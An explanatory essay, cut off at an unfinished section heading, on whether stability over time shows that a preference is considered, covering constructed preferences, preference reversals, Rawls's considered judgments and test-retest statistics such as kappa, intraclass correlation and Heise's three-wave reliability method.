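# Stability Over Time as a Sign of a Considered Preference

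## What is a considered preference, and why expect it to last?

Preference stability is the degree to which a person gives the same answer when asked about the same choice more than once. Economists who put a price on clean air, doctors who ask patients about treatments and psychologists who study decisions are interested in it because a person who repeats an answer seems to mean it. If a patient names one treatment on Monday and a different one two weeks later, she seems to have been guessing.

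Stability is an imperfect sign that a preference is considered, because people sometimes change their answer after thinking hard about a question and sometimes keep an answer they have barely thought about. Stability is also harder to interpret when people work out what they want in conversation with an AI assistant, as some now do. If their answer holds afterwards, the conversation may have helped them settle the matter, or it may only have made them stick to whatever they happened to say at the time.

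### One stroller, two buyers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is an evaluation because it concerns what is worth having or doing rather than what is the case, subjective because it belongs to somebody, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another. Wanting a baby stroller therefore doesn't count as a preference until it involves a comparison, such as preferring a light stroller to a heavy one.

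The stroller example comes from Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), a study of how consumers come to know what they like. An expectant father shops for a stroller, a product he has never had reason to think about. He notices that some are heavy and some are light. A heavy one might be steadier, or a light one might be easier to steer. He doesn't know whether weight is good or bad, let alone how much it should count against price or ease of folding. An experienced mother who once owned a heavy stroller is certain that light ones are better and looks only at those.

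Suppose a clerk asks each of them which kind they prefer, and both say "light". The mother has a considered preference, meaning one that a person holds after learning and weighing the relevant facts and reasons. The father has a constructed preference, which he forms when the clerk asks because he has no earlier one to recall. If he says "light" only because the light model is nearest the door, his preference is also arbitrary, meaning that what caused it is not a reason for it.

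A preference can be both constructed and considered. The father might fold both models, push them around the shop and think about the stairs to his flat before saying "light". He would then have constructed his preference on the spot, and also considered it. The mother might have been buying light strollers out of habit, without ever asking herself why, in which case she would be recalling a preference that she never considered.

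Some of the confusion comes from the word "constructed". In *Values and preferences*, Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) distinguish two meanings. A constructed preference can be one that is sensitive to context, as when the display by the door determines the choice. It can also be one that the person calculates while choosing, and Warren and colleagues argue that many preferences are constructed in this sense, some much more than others. Calculating a preference in this way is not a fault. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue that people have to construct preferences at least some of the time, and that their rationality depends on whether they do so reasonably.

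Hausman (2012), in *Constructing Preferences*, sets fairly demanding requirements for forming a preference reasonably. The person has to identify the alternatives and their properties, weigh what counts for and against each, trace how actions lead to outcomes, and judge how probable and how valuable those outcomes are. He argues more broadly that preferences are more than matters of taste and are open to rational scrutiny, as judgments are. Unless something like this is true, "considered preference" means little, because there would be nothing to consider.

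Even a patient shopper may not find a single answer. Before he thinks about it, the father has no preference between the light stroller and the heavy one, but he doesn't regard them as equally good either. Philosophers call such a preference incomplete, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes three ways it can turn out. Sometimes the gap has exactly one resolution, which the person can reach by learning more or by introspection. Sometimes it has several, and nothing determines in advance which one he will reach. Sometimes it has none, because the advantages of each option can't be compared on a common scale. If the father's gap has several resolutions, he could spend two equally careful afternoons in the shop and choose a different stroller each time, and either choice would deserve to be called considered.

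### Preferences built during the asking

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed about two decades of experiments and found evidence that people construct their preferences when they have to choose, at least when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar. People choosing a job, house or surgical treatment do not read the answer off a "master list", as he put it. Their preference depends partly on how the question is worded and the form in which they have to reply. This evidence counts against the older view in economics that people already have a complete ranking of their options and consult it when they choose.

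The best-known piece of that evidence comes partly from a Las Vegas casino, where Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Each person first chose between the two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. People chose the two bets about equally often, but they put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

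Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, which means that the order of a person's preferences should not depend on the method used to elicit them. Choosing and pricing should therefore give the same order. Slovic's explanation for why they did not was that the two methods lead people to think differently. A person naming a price starts from the amount to be won, which is already a sum of money, and adjusts it down for the odds, usually not far enough. This is a case of anchoring, in which a first number, option or suggestion pulls later answers towards it. A person choosing between bets pays more attention to the chance of winning.

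Economists disliked the result and tried hard to eliminate it. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including the worry that people behave oddly around psychologists, and redesigned the experiment to address them, but the reversals remained. Later teams eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which suggests that people can learn to avoid reversals when the penalties are large enough. Outside such settings, the effect extends well beyond gambling. In one problem that Slovic described, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the same two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

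Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, attribute people's lack of ready answers to limited processing capacity, because nobody has the time or attention to rank everything in advance. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, start from the number of situations a person might face. People cannot know what they want in all of them, so they have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. The father in the shop presumably wants to keep the baby safe, spare his back and have some money left over. He still has to work out from these values how heavy a stroller he wants, and the shop display, the clerk or a stray remark can influence him as he does so.

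*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) argues that if people build many of their preferences when someone asks them a question about value, then measuring preferences is closer to architecture than to archaeology, and needs a building code. The paper describes faults that can occur during construction and offers guidelines for avoiding them. On this view, a preference can be constructed well or badly. Slovic similarly writes that quite different justifications for a choice could be equally legitimate, provided that people have derived them thoughtfully.

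This doesn't mean that people construct their preferences entirely from scratch. Payne and Schkade looked for a part of these preferences that stays stable. Payne presented their study at a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop, and the workshop's proceedings, *Stated Preference* (Environmental Law Institute, 2000), summarise it. Participants valued five environmental programmes: clearer air at the Grand Canyon, protection for migratory birds, protection for salmon, prevention of oil spills, and the return of the red wolf to the Great Smoky Mountains. In one session they stated how much they would pay for each programme. In another, two weeks earlier or later, they answered questions about how important and how serious each problem was. The researchers randomised the order of the programmes for each person.

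People offered much more for a programme when it came first than when it came anywhere else in the series. This is compatible with ordinary economics, since someone who has already pledged money to the birds has less left for the salmon. But the total for all five programmes should then be roughly the same whatever the order, and it wasn't. People offered much more for air, birds and salmon when oil spills (the programme they valued most) came first and wolves (the one they valued least) came second than when those two were reversed. Payne took this to mean that people made up a number for the first question, which then anchored their later answers.

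Still, people put oil spills above the other programmes however the researchers asked. Payne and Schkade concluded that an answer of this kind combines the person's stable values, the systematic effects of the task and its context, and random error. For unfamiliar goods, they thought the task and context often affect the answer at least as much as either stable values or random error.

Hoeffler and Ariely take a similar middle position, but they add that preferences change in kind as people gain experience. The constructive account describes newcomers fairly well, and the economists' account becomes the better description with experience. The father is a newcomer, and the mother has some experience.

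### Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment

The word "considered" has a longer history in moral philosophy, where the standard reference is John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) wanted to test moral principles against sensible people's judgments about particular cases, so he had to specify which people and which judgments were suitable. He called these people competent judges. They need no more than normal intelligence, but they must know the relevant facts, sympathetically understand the conflicting interests, and be reasonable, which includes being willing to reconsider an opinion in light of new evidence or reasons.

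Seven conditions then pick out the *considered* judgments among everything such people say.

- The judge is safe from any foreseeable consequences of the judgment, such as punishment for deciding one way.
- The judge does not stand to gain from it in any immediate, personal way.
- The case involves a real conflict of interests, and preferably one that is not especially difficult and is likely to come up in ordinary life.
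- A careful inquiry into the facts has come first, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge feels certain of the judgment.
- The judgment is stable.
- The judge reaches it without consciously applying ethical principles. Otherwise it would be circular to use the judgment as a test of those principles.

Of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment, the two that bear on stability over time are felt certainty and stability itself. Rawls called the feeling "certitude" to distinguish it from logical certainty, which is a relation between a claim and its evidence. A judge can feel certain with very little evidence. Rawls still required the feeling, because it seems more useful to study judgments that people feel to be correct than ones that look wrong or confused even to the people who make them.

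He counted a judgment as stable only if there was evidence that competent judges, at other times and in other places, had reached the same judgment on similar cases. One person repeating herself was not enough. A judgment fails this test if competent judges decide such cases one way one day and another way the next, or if a third of them go one way, a third go the opposite way and the rest don't know. He required this because it seemed unreasonable to have confidence in a judgment if competent people disagree about it.

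That reason covers agreement *between* people. Rawls offered no separate argument for the other half of the condition, stability over time, but a similar one is easy to supply. We can treat a person's earlier and later selves as two competent judges. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong or has missed something, and it would be rash to trust either without knowing which. But the argument depends on the two judges being independent. If the later self remembers the earlier judgment and would feel foolish contradicting it, its agreement adds little evidence.

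Twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described considered judgments more briefly. He excluded judgments that people make hesitantly or with little confidence, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. He still required confidence, but no longer listed agreement across judges and times as a separate requirement.

Only some of these conditions carry over from moral judgments to preferences. The requirement to look into the facts carries over, and so, more or less, does felt certainty. The ban on having a stake in the outcome does not, because the father is choosing a stroller for his own use and ought to consider his own back. The stability condition carries over only in part. It still requires a person to agree with himself over time, but not with other people, because one competent parent may live up four flights of stairs and another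 at the end of a gravel track, and they have no reason to want the same stroller.

In 1951 stability was part of what made a judgment considered. Now people more often treat it as a *sign* that a preference is considered, and by "considered" they mean that the person has taken in the facts and weighed the reasons. Someone who includes stability in the definition cannot also offer it as evidence that a preference meets the definition.

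### How much a repeated answer proves

Set out in full, the inference from a repeated answer runs like this:

1. A considered preference rests on reasons, and the reasons behind it usually last. The father's stairs will still be there next month.
2. An answer that a person makes up on the spot depends on passing circumstances, such as which model stood by the door.
3. So if the person gives the same answer on a later occasion, that favours the view that the preference is considered.

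The conclusion is about probability, and a likelihood ratio is the natural way to state it. The ratio compares how often a repeat would happen if the preference were considered with how often it would happen if it weren't:

odds after the repeat = odds before × P(repeat | considered) ÷ P(repeat | not considered)

The vertical bar reads "given that the preference is". Suppose there is an even chance, before asking again, that the father's "light" was considered, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that people with a considered preference repeat it 90% of the time, while people without one in effect choose between light and heavy at random and so repeat themselves 50% of the time. (The first figure shouldn't be 100%, because even settled people may change their answers.) The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. One repeat turns odds of 1 to 1 into 1.8 to 1, which is a probability of 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or about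 0.64. A second repeat multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, to 3.24 to 1, and the probability rises to about 0.76.

That is a real but modest gain. On these numbers, it takes five repeats in a row to reach about 95%, and few people would tolerate a clerk asking that many times. A *changed* answer would be stronger evidence than a repeated one, since it multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, and lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.17.

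The result also depends on the starting odds. For a newcomer like the father, it may be more realistic to start with a 20% chance that his answer was considered, and hearing "light" a second time raises that only to 31%. For the experienced mother, starting at 80%, the same repeat raises it to 88%. The number of options also matters. If the shop had five kinds of stroller and an unconsidered answer landed on any of them at random, it would repeat only one time in five. The ratio would then be 4.5, and a single repeat would raise a 50% chance to 82%.

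All these figures depend on the assumption that unconsidered answers are random, which is the weakest part of the inference. If the light model stood by the door every week and tipped the father's answer each time he came in, his answer would be as arbitrary as before, but it would repeat. If arbitrary answers repeat 90% of the time, just as considered ones do, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and even a hundred repeats would leave the odds unchanged. So we can't interpret a high rate of repetition without some idea of how often unconsidered answers would have repeated.

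Payne and Schkade's three ingredients help to show when this is likely to happen. Asking the same question again tests for random error, which will probably differ the second time. It does not reveal the effects of task and context if those stay the same. The casino gamblers' prices favoured the long shot for a systematic reason, so most of them would very likely have priced the bets the same way a week later. Their prices and their choices would both have looked stable, even though the two implied opposite preferences.

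The ratio's denominator covers more than random answers. Preferences that aren't considered also include habits, opinions borrowed from other people, and answers people repeat because they remember giving them last time. Constructed preferences can be stable too. People would repeat many of these answers more than half the time, so 1.8 is probably too high as a general figure, and in some settings it may be far too high.

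### When the thinking has had help

Suppose the father now uses a reflection aid, a tool meant to help people work out what they prefer. These days it is usually an AI assistant. He describes his flat, his car and his budget, talks it over for twenty minutes and ends up saying "light". A month later he says "light" again. He could have given the same answer for several reasons.

A preference can become stable through consolidation, when the person has worked out reasons that he would endorse with or without this assistant. The conversation may have drawn his attention to the stairs, but they are a reason to choose a light stroller whoever mentions them. (Hoeffler and Ariely use "consolidation" more loosely, for any settling of preferences with experience.) A preference can also become stable through entrenchment, when commitment, repetition or one-sided reasons make it unresponsive to good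 contrary reasons. If the assistant gave him six arguments for light strollers and none for heavy ones, and he has since defended his choice to the whole family, he may dismiss the news that the light model tips over on kerbs. By Rawls's standard he would no longer be a competent judge of the matter, because he is unwilling to reconsider. A third possibility is lock-in, where a preference persists because the assistant or the surroundings keep feeding it back to him or hiding the alternatives. An assistant that stored "prefers light strollers" and never showed him a heavy one again would produce lock-in without changing his mind about anything.

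People helped construct each other's preferences long before there were AI assistants. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on informed consent in medicine, where a doctor lays out the options, chooses how to frame them and then asks the patient what she wants. MacLean argued that such a doctor helps build the preference as well as recording it, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. He offered no simple rules for doing this. Fischhoff and colleagues write more generally that people look for cues about what they want in a world that may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative, and that their chances improve as they come to understand what is shaping their conclusions. The father who says "light" for the second time may have been influenced in any of these ways, and his answer would sound the same.

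## How is stability over time measured?

The simplest way to measure stability is to ask the same people the same question again after an interval, a method called test-retest. The flip rate is the share of people whose answer changes, and the percentage agreement is the share whose answer stays the same. If 100 parents say in March which kind of stroller they prefer, and 18 of them give a different answer in April, the flip rate is 18% and the percentage agreement is 82%.

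The parents could reach 82% agreement without any of them having made up their minds, so that figure doesn't show that most of them know what they want.

### Matches that happen by chance

Suppose every parent answers at random in both March and April, with a 90% chance of saying "light" and a 10% chance of saying "heavy" each time. The chance of saying "light" twice is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of saying "heavy" twice is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. So 82% of the parents give matching answers, even though their two answers are unrelated. A repeated answer is therefore weak evidence of a considered preference. If people with a considered preference repeat it 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.1, compared with 1.8 when unconsidered answers are split evenly between the two strollers.

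Cohen's kappa, a statistic that dates from 1960, corrects for these chance matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if all the answers match and 0 if they match only as often as they would by chance. For the parents who answer at random, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, which is 0. If 90% of their answers had matched, it would be 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. Among parents who split evenly between light and heavy, chance produces 50% agreement, so 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

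Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three reviewers classified 57 clinical trials. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was only 0.04, because almost all the trials had randomised individuals, which made chance agreement very high. Zec and colleagues instead recommend Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently and usually stays closer to the raw percentage.

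AC1 is not clearly better for measuring preferences. For the parents who answer at random, it puts chance agreement at 18% and gives a score of 0.78, which seems far too high for random answers. But the same answers could come from parents who all want a light stroller, with one in ten misspeaking each time. Agreement would still be 82% and kappa 0, because in both cases a parent's first answer doesn't help predict the second. Kappa measures whether differences between people last, and people who all want the same thing have no such differences. It is therefore safest to report the raw agreement and the share choosing each option alongside kappa.

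### What a flip rate means for one person

Someone who leans strongly towards one option can still give different answers when asked twice. Suppose a parent choosing a stroller would say "light" 86% of the time if a clerk could ask her over and over. Two of her answers differ if she says "light" and then "heavy", or the reverse, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. A flip rate of 24% therefore doesn't mean that 24% of people have no real preference.

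A group of parents like her, who each say "light" 86% of the time, would have a flip rate of 24%. So would a group in which 52% always give the same answer and 48% toss a coin each time. Asking twice can't distinguish the two groups, but asking many times could. Over ten askings, only about 22% of the first group would give the same answer every time, compared with about 52% of the second.

Flip rates also don't measure how far people's preferences have moved. One father would pay £40 extra for the light model in March and only £5 extra in April. Another would pay £2 extra for the light model in March and £2 extra for the heavy one in April. Only the second father's choice flips, though the first's preference has changed much more. Smith and Stephenson make a related point in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments on the 1972, 1973, 1974, and 1978 General Social Surveys*, that a small push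 changes many answers when opinions cluster near the dividing line between the two sides, and few when they lie far from it.

### The average, the ranking and the individual

Prices and ratings show how far an answer has moved, but hardly anyone repeats a number exactly, so counting matches is of little use. Researchers often calculate a test-retest correlation instead, usually Pearson's *r*. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the people who gave high numbers the first time also gave high numbers the second time.

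The correlation between two sets of answers can be perfect even if everyone changes their answer. As *The Case for Using the Repeatability Coefficient When Calculating Test–Retest Reliability* explains, *r* shows only how closely the pairs of answers follow a straight line. Suppose four parents rate a light stroller 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. A month later, after a friend has praised light strollers to all of them, they rate it 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is 1 because every rating rose by the same amount.

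The intraclass correlation can take a shift like this into account:

intraclass correlation = differences between people ÷ (differences between people + shift between askings + random error)

Each term is a variance, the usual measure of spread. The parents' ratings have a variance of 6.67, the two monthly averages (5 and 7) have a variance of 2, and there is no random error because everyone moved by the same amount. The result is 6.67 ÷ 8.67, or 0.77. This version measures *absolute agreement*. A *consistency* version leaves out this shift and would give 1. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) recommend comparing the versions, because a higher figure for consistency than for absolute agreement reveals a systematic shift.

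Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, recommend absolute agreement for retests of patient questionnaires. Such retests assume the patients' condition hasn't changed, so researchers need to know if everyone's score has drifted. Qin and colleagues also warn that an intraclass correlation depends on who is in the sample. If the four parents had started at 4, 5, 6 and 7 and each had still risen by two points, the figure would have been only 0.45, because the differences between the parents would have been smaller.

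A group's average can stay the same while its members change their minds. If 20 of the 100 parents switch from light to heavy and another 20 switch from heavy to light, the shop will sell the same number of each, even though 40 people have changed their answer. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2018), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, questioned the same people in three rounds between 2013 and 2015. The group's attitudes to risk and delay were very stable, but individuals' answers often were not.

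People can also keep their ranking relative to each other while their own preferences change, as the four parents did. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* points out that psychologists generally mean this kind of stability when they call a personality trait stable, and do not require each person to stay at the same level. A shop deciding how many light strollers to order needs only a stable average. But neither the average nor the father's place in the ranking can replace his own answers in judging whether his "light" was considered.

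### Why two askings are not enough

An answer can change for two reasons. One is what Smith and Stephenson call measurement error, when the recorded answer isn't the person's correct answer, perhaps because they misheard the question, guessed, or said "light" and the interviewer ticked "heavy". The other is true change, when the correct answer itself changes.

Smith and Stephenson show how real changes of mind and response errors combine. Suppose that 10% of people really change their minds between two askings, and that a random 10% of answers are wrong at each asking. The observed flip rate is then 24.4%, more than twice the true rate. About two-thirds of the apparent changers (16.2% of the whole group) haven't changed their minds. Another 1.8% of the group changed their minds without appearing to, because an error hid the change.

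Asking the same question twice can't separate error from real change, because it produces only one flip rate or correlation, which depends on both. A researcher can get around this by assuming that either error or change is zero. Assuming no change is reasonable for a question about where someone was born, since any difference between the answers must be an error, but such assumptions are much less reasonable for a preference.

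Researchers can also ask people why their answers differ. The General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, did this for 17 questions in 1972 and 1973. When someone's second answer didn't match the first, the interviewer read out both and asked for an explanation. People attributed almost half of the mismatches to new circumstances or a change of opinion. About two-fifths came from misunderstandings, guesses and recording mistakes, and the cause of the remaining tenth was unclear.

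These explanations have errors of their own. Some people said they had changed their minds about facts that could not have changed, such as where they had lived at 16. The interviewers also had no reason to question anyone who gave the same wrong answer twice.

### What a third asking adds

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a way to separate random error from real change by asking the same question three times. It relies on the fact that real changes build up over time and random errors don't. If the father misspeaks in March, that doesn't affect what he says in April or May, so random error should weaken the March-to-May correlation no more than the March-to-April one. But people have had longer to change their minds by May, so real change should weaken the March-to-May correlation more.

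The calculation uses two quantities. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's answers that is not random error. Stability, in Heise's sense, is the correlation there would be between people's preferences at two times if random error didn't get in the way. The observed correlation is the product of the two. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second askings, *s*₁₂ the stability between them, and so on, then:

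*r*₁₂ = reliability × *s*₁₂

*r*₂₃ = reliability × *s*₂₃

*r*₁₃ = reliability × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃

The last line assumes that stability over the whole period is the product of the stabilities over its two parts. If we multiply the first two lines together and divide by the third, everything on the right cancels except reliability:

reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ ÷ *r*₁₃

Suppose the correlation between each pair of adjacent askings is 0.60 and the correlation between the first and third is 0.54. Reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 ÷ 0.54, or 0.67, so about a third of the variation in people's answers is random error. Dividing 0.54 by 0.67 gives a first-to-third stability of 0.81, so the raw correlation considerably understates how stable people's preferences are.

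The result depends heavily on the correlation over the longer gap. If it had also been 0.60, reliability would have been 0.60 and stability 1, so all the inconsistency would have been error. *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes* (1979) describes how American political surveys in the 1950s came close to this pattern, and scholars have argued about what it means. If the correlation had been 0.36, reliability would have been 1 and stability 0.36, so all the inconsistency would have been real change. The adjacent correlations are the same in every case, so a researcher who stopped after two askings could not have told which case applied.

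A stability of 0.81 is a correlation. It measures how well people kept their positions relative to each other, so it would not fall if everyone's liking for light strollers rose by the same small amount. It does not mean that 81% of people kept their preference.

Researchers still use descendants of Heise's method. In *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, Antoun and Cernat (2026) applied one of these methods to 20 years of household surveys from seven countries. They estimated a reliability of about 0.94 for factual questions, such as the number of people in the household, and about 0.77 for people's assessments of their own lives, such as job satisfaction. By these estimates, nearly a quarter of the variation in the self-assessments was random error. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu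 and colleagues applied a related model to attitudes to risk. This model also estimates how quickly preferences change.

### What breaks the calculation

Heise's method assumes that errors in different rounds of asking are unrelated. It therefore counts a constant influence, such as the light stroller by the door, as part of people's preferences. In the worked example, suppose that half of the random error were instead a bias of this kind that repeated exactly each time. The adjacent correlations would rise to 0.77 and the first-to-third correlation to 0.71. Reliability would then be 0.83 and stability 0.85, so an arbitrary influence would have made the parents' preferences look both better measured and more stable than before.

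In 1973 and 1974 the General Social Survey interviewed people in person for more than an hour, then telephoned them about six or seven weeks later and again about a month after that. The calls lasted 10 to 15 minutes and put the questions in a different order. Across 57 questions with two possible answers, an average of 90% of answers matched between the two calls, but only 87% between the interview and either call. The second call matched the interview almost as well as the first did, so the shorter gap between the calls can't easily explain the difference. Smith and Stephenson concluded that some errors repeat when the conditions of the interview repeat. They warned that using identical conditions every time would raise the agreement only by hiding these errors.

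Antoun and Cernat say an advantage of their method is that it needs no assumption about whether people remember their earlier answers. This is hard to accept without qualification, since people who remember a mistaken answer may repeat it. The risk is probably small in their data, because most of the surveys left a year between interviews.

Another assumption is that a person's next preference depends only on the current one. A father who switches to preferring heavy strollers for a month and then returns to his old opinion violates this assumption. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999), even minor departures from the assumed pattern can badly bias the estimate of reliability. Heise also assumed that reliability is the same all three times the question is asked. In 1970, Wiley and Wiley proposed assuming a constant amount of random error instead, which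 allows reliability to vary if people's underlying preferences become more or less spread out.

Very fast changes cause a different problem. Smith and Stephenson imagine a perfect count of how many people are within a hundred feet of someone. The number changes from hour to hour, so counts taken two weeks apart would match no worse than counts taken one week apart, and the method would make a perfect measure look unreliable. Similarly, if the father wants a light stroller only on days when his back hurts, his accurate answers may look like they contain random errors.

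The estimates are also sensitive to chance differences between samples. In the worked example, lowering the first-to-third correlation from 0.54 to 0.50 reduces the stability from 0.81 to 0.69, and raising it to 0.58 increases the stability to 0.93. Changes of this size are ordinary sampling error in a study of about 300 people. The method can even produce a stability greater than 1, which is impossible. This would happen for 16 of the 32 questions and scales that Smith and Stephenson considered suitable for the method, because the first and third answers correlated more strongly than the first and second. Similar problems occur in much larger studies. Antoun and Cernat ran 291 models and had to re-estimate 49 of them in a different way because those models failed or gave negative variances at first.

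### How long to wait

To test whether someone's first answer was considered, the interval between askings should be long enough for them to forget that answer and for passing influences to fade, but short enough that their reasons are likely to be the same. Over a longer interval, some people will have good reason to change their minds. A father who has since moved to a ground-floor flat, for example, should reconsider how much a stroller's weight matters, so a different answer from him wouldn't show that his first was unconsidered.

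Memory distorts measurements of stability most when people want to look consistent, because they may repeat an answer they remember even though they have since changed their minds or realised it was a mistake. From the research available in the 1970s, Smith and Stephenson judged that this effect fades quickly and is usually trivial after several weeks. But that research mostly concerned questions in long tests and surveys, and people probably remember a single important choice, such as which operation they wanted, for much longer.

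Fading memory can also look like a change of mind. Suppose nobody's preference changes, and answers from any two askings would correlate at 0.60 if people didn't remember what they said before. If people partly remember their most recent answer, this might raise both adjacent correlations to 0.70 but leave the first-to-third correlation at 0.60. Heise's formula would then give a reliability of 0.82 and a first-to-third stability of 0.73, instead of the correct 0.60 and 1.

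Asking the first time can also affect the preference, because a parent who has never thought about stroller weight may then start reading about it. In surveys that return to the same people for years, answers sometimes become more consistent as people get used to the questions. Antoun and Cernat cite a British survey in which the reliability of four sets of questions rose over 11 rounds. Either practice at answering or thinking the questions over could produce such a rise, and the reliability figures alone don't show which it was.

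The people who answer twice may also differ from those who drop out. In the General Social Survey's retests, between 72% and 82% of the people selected took part in the first follow-up, and in 1973 only 62% took part in both follow-ups. Most of those missing from the first follow-up couldn't be reached, often because they had no telephone or hadn't given a number. If 10% of the 62% who stayed had changed an answer, and 30% of those who left would have done so, the flip rate for everyone would be nearly 18%, but the study would report 10%. Researchers can check whether the two groups gave similar answers at the start, but they can't know what the missing people would have said later.

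### Asking again without asking for the same answer

Shuffling the order of the options helps expose answers that depend on position. A parent who always picks whichever of two strollers comes first will repeat the same choice every time if the order stays fixed, but the choices will match only about half the time if the researcher randomises it. Changing the order of the questions, or switching from an interview to a written form, helps expose answers that depend on question order or format. Agreement will usually fall, but the answers that stay the same are better evidence of a preference that doesn't depend on how someone asked about it.

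Equivalent items make it harder to answer from memory. The researcher might ask about two strollers in March and, in April, about a different pair with the same difference in weight and price. This works only if the pairs are equivalent, because otherwise a parent may have a good reason to choose differently. Psychologists who write tests can use many interchangeable questions on one subject, but most surveys have room for only one or two. Smith and Stephenson thought even 10 to 12 per subject might be too few.

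A hidden repeat is the same question asked again in a single sitting, with enough other questions in between that people may not notice. Few people really change their minds in twenty minutes, so most mismatches must be errors. In Smith and Stephenson's example, where 10% of answers are wrong at each asking, a hidden repeat would produce mismatches 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of the time. The flip rate over the longer interval was 24.4%. Simply subtracting one from the other gives 6.4%, which is too low because some errors cancel real changes. The correct formula is:

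true change = (later flip rate − same-day flip rate) ÷ (1 − 2 × same-day flip rate)

This gives 0.064 ÷ 0.64, or 10%, which is the true figure. The calculation is correct only if errors are as common and as independent on the same day as they are later. People who recognise the repeated question may copy their earlier answer, and the researcher will then underestimate the error and overestimate how many people changed their minds.

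## How often do people change their answers when nobody tries to persuade them?

People sometimes change their answers even when nobody has argued with them and nothing relevant has happened. Researchers need to know how common this is before they can tell whether a conversation with an AI assistant has made anyone's preferences less stable. If 15% of parents change their choice between two strollers after talking to an assistant, but 15% of parents who talked to nobody also change theirs, the conversation has not made parents any less consistent.

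How often people change their answers depends greatly on the subject of the question and on how researchers count changes. When people face the same easy choice many times, they may depart from their usual answer less than one time in a hundred. In some studies of seriously ill patients, more than half changed their minds at least once.

### Willingness to take risks

Bagaïni and colleagues gathered repeated measurements of people's willingness to take risks from 33 panels, which are surveys repeated with the same people over time. The panels covered 579,114 people and 358 ways of measuring attitudes to risk. In some measures, people describe themselves, for example by saying whether they are generally willing to take risks. In others, they report how often they do something risky, such as drinking, or complete a task, such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a simulated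 balloon.

Reliability averaged 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for reported behaviour and 0.25 for tasks. Random error therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the differences between people's self-descriptions and about three-quarters of those between their task scores. The low figure for tasks is surprising because measures with several items are usually more reliable, and most tasks involve many choices while most of the other measures are single questions. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that a tightly structured task may leave little room for a person's own tendencies, and that scores may partly reflect how well people handle numbers.

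The averages also cover a wide range. Reliability was 0.91 for reports of smoking and 0.18 for reports of ethically risky behaviour. Smoking comes out so high because someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day this year will probably smoke about as many next year, even if she would like to stop. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that reports of risky behaviour can reflect addiction or the opportunity to take a risk, as well as an appetite for it.

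People can also give stable answers on two measures that give conflicting results. The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs of measures, 0.41 between self-descriptions, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds.

Random error is an obvious suspect, since two noisy measures of the same thing will never agree perfectly. There is a standard formula for how well they should agree if their errors are unrelated:

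expected correlation = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If self-descriptions, reported behaviour and tasks all measured the same attitude to risk, self-descriptions would correlate with reported behaviour at √(0.61 × 0.60), or about 0.60, and with tasks at √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. The actual correlations are far lower, so measurement error can't be the main reason they are low. Bagaïni and colleagues reached the same conclusion after finding that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. It mattered much more whether the two measures were of the same kind and whether they concerned the same area of life.

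Suppose that every year a woman calls herself cautious, drives too fast because she is always late for work, and picks the riskier lottery because she finds the odds confusing. All three are stable, but only her description of herself has much to do with her attitude to risk. A high retest correlation shows that something about a person has lasted, but it takes other evidence to show that this is a preference, let alone a considered one.

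### Who should get the kidney?

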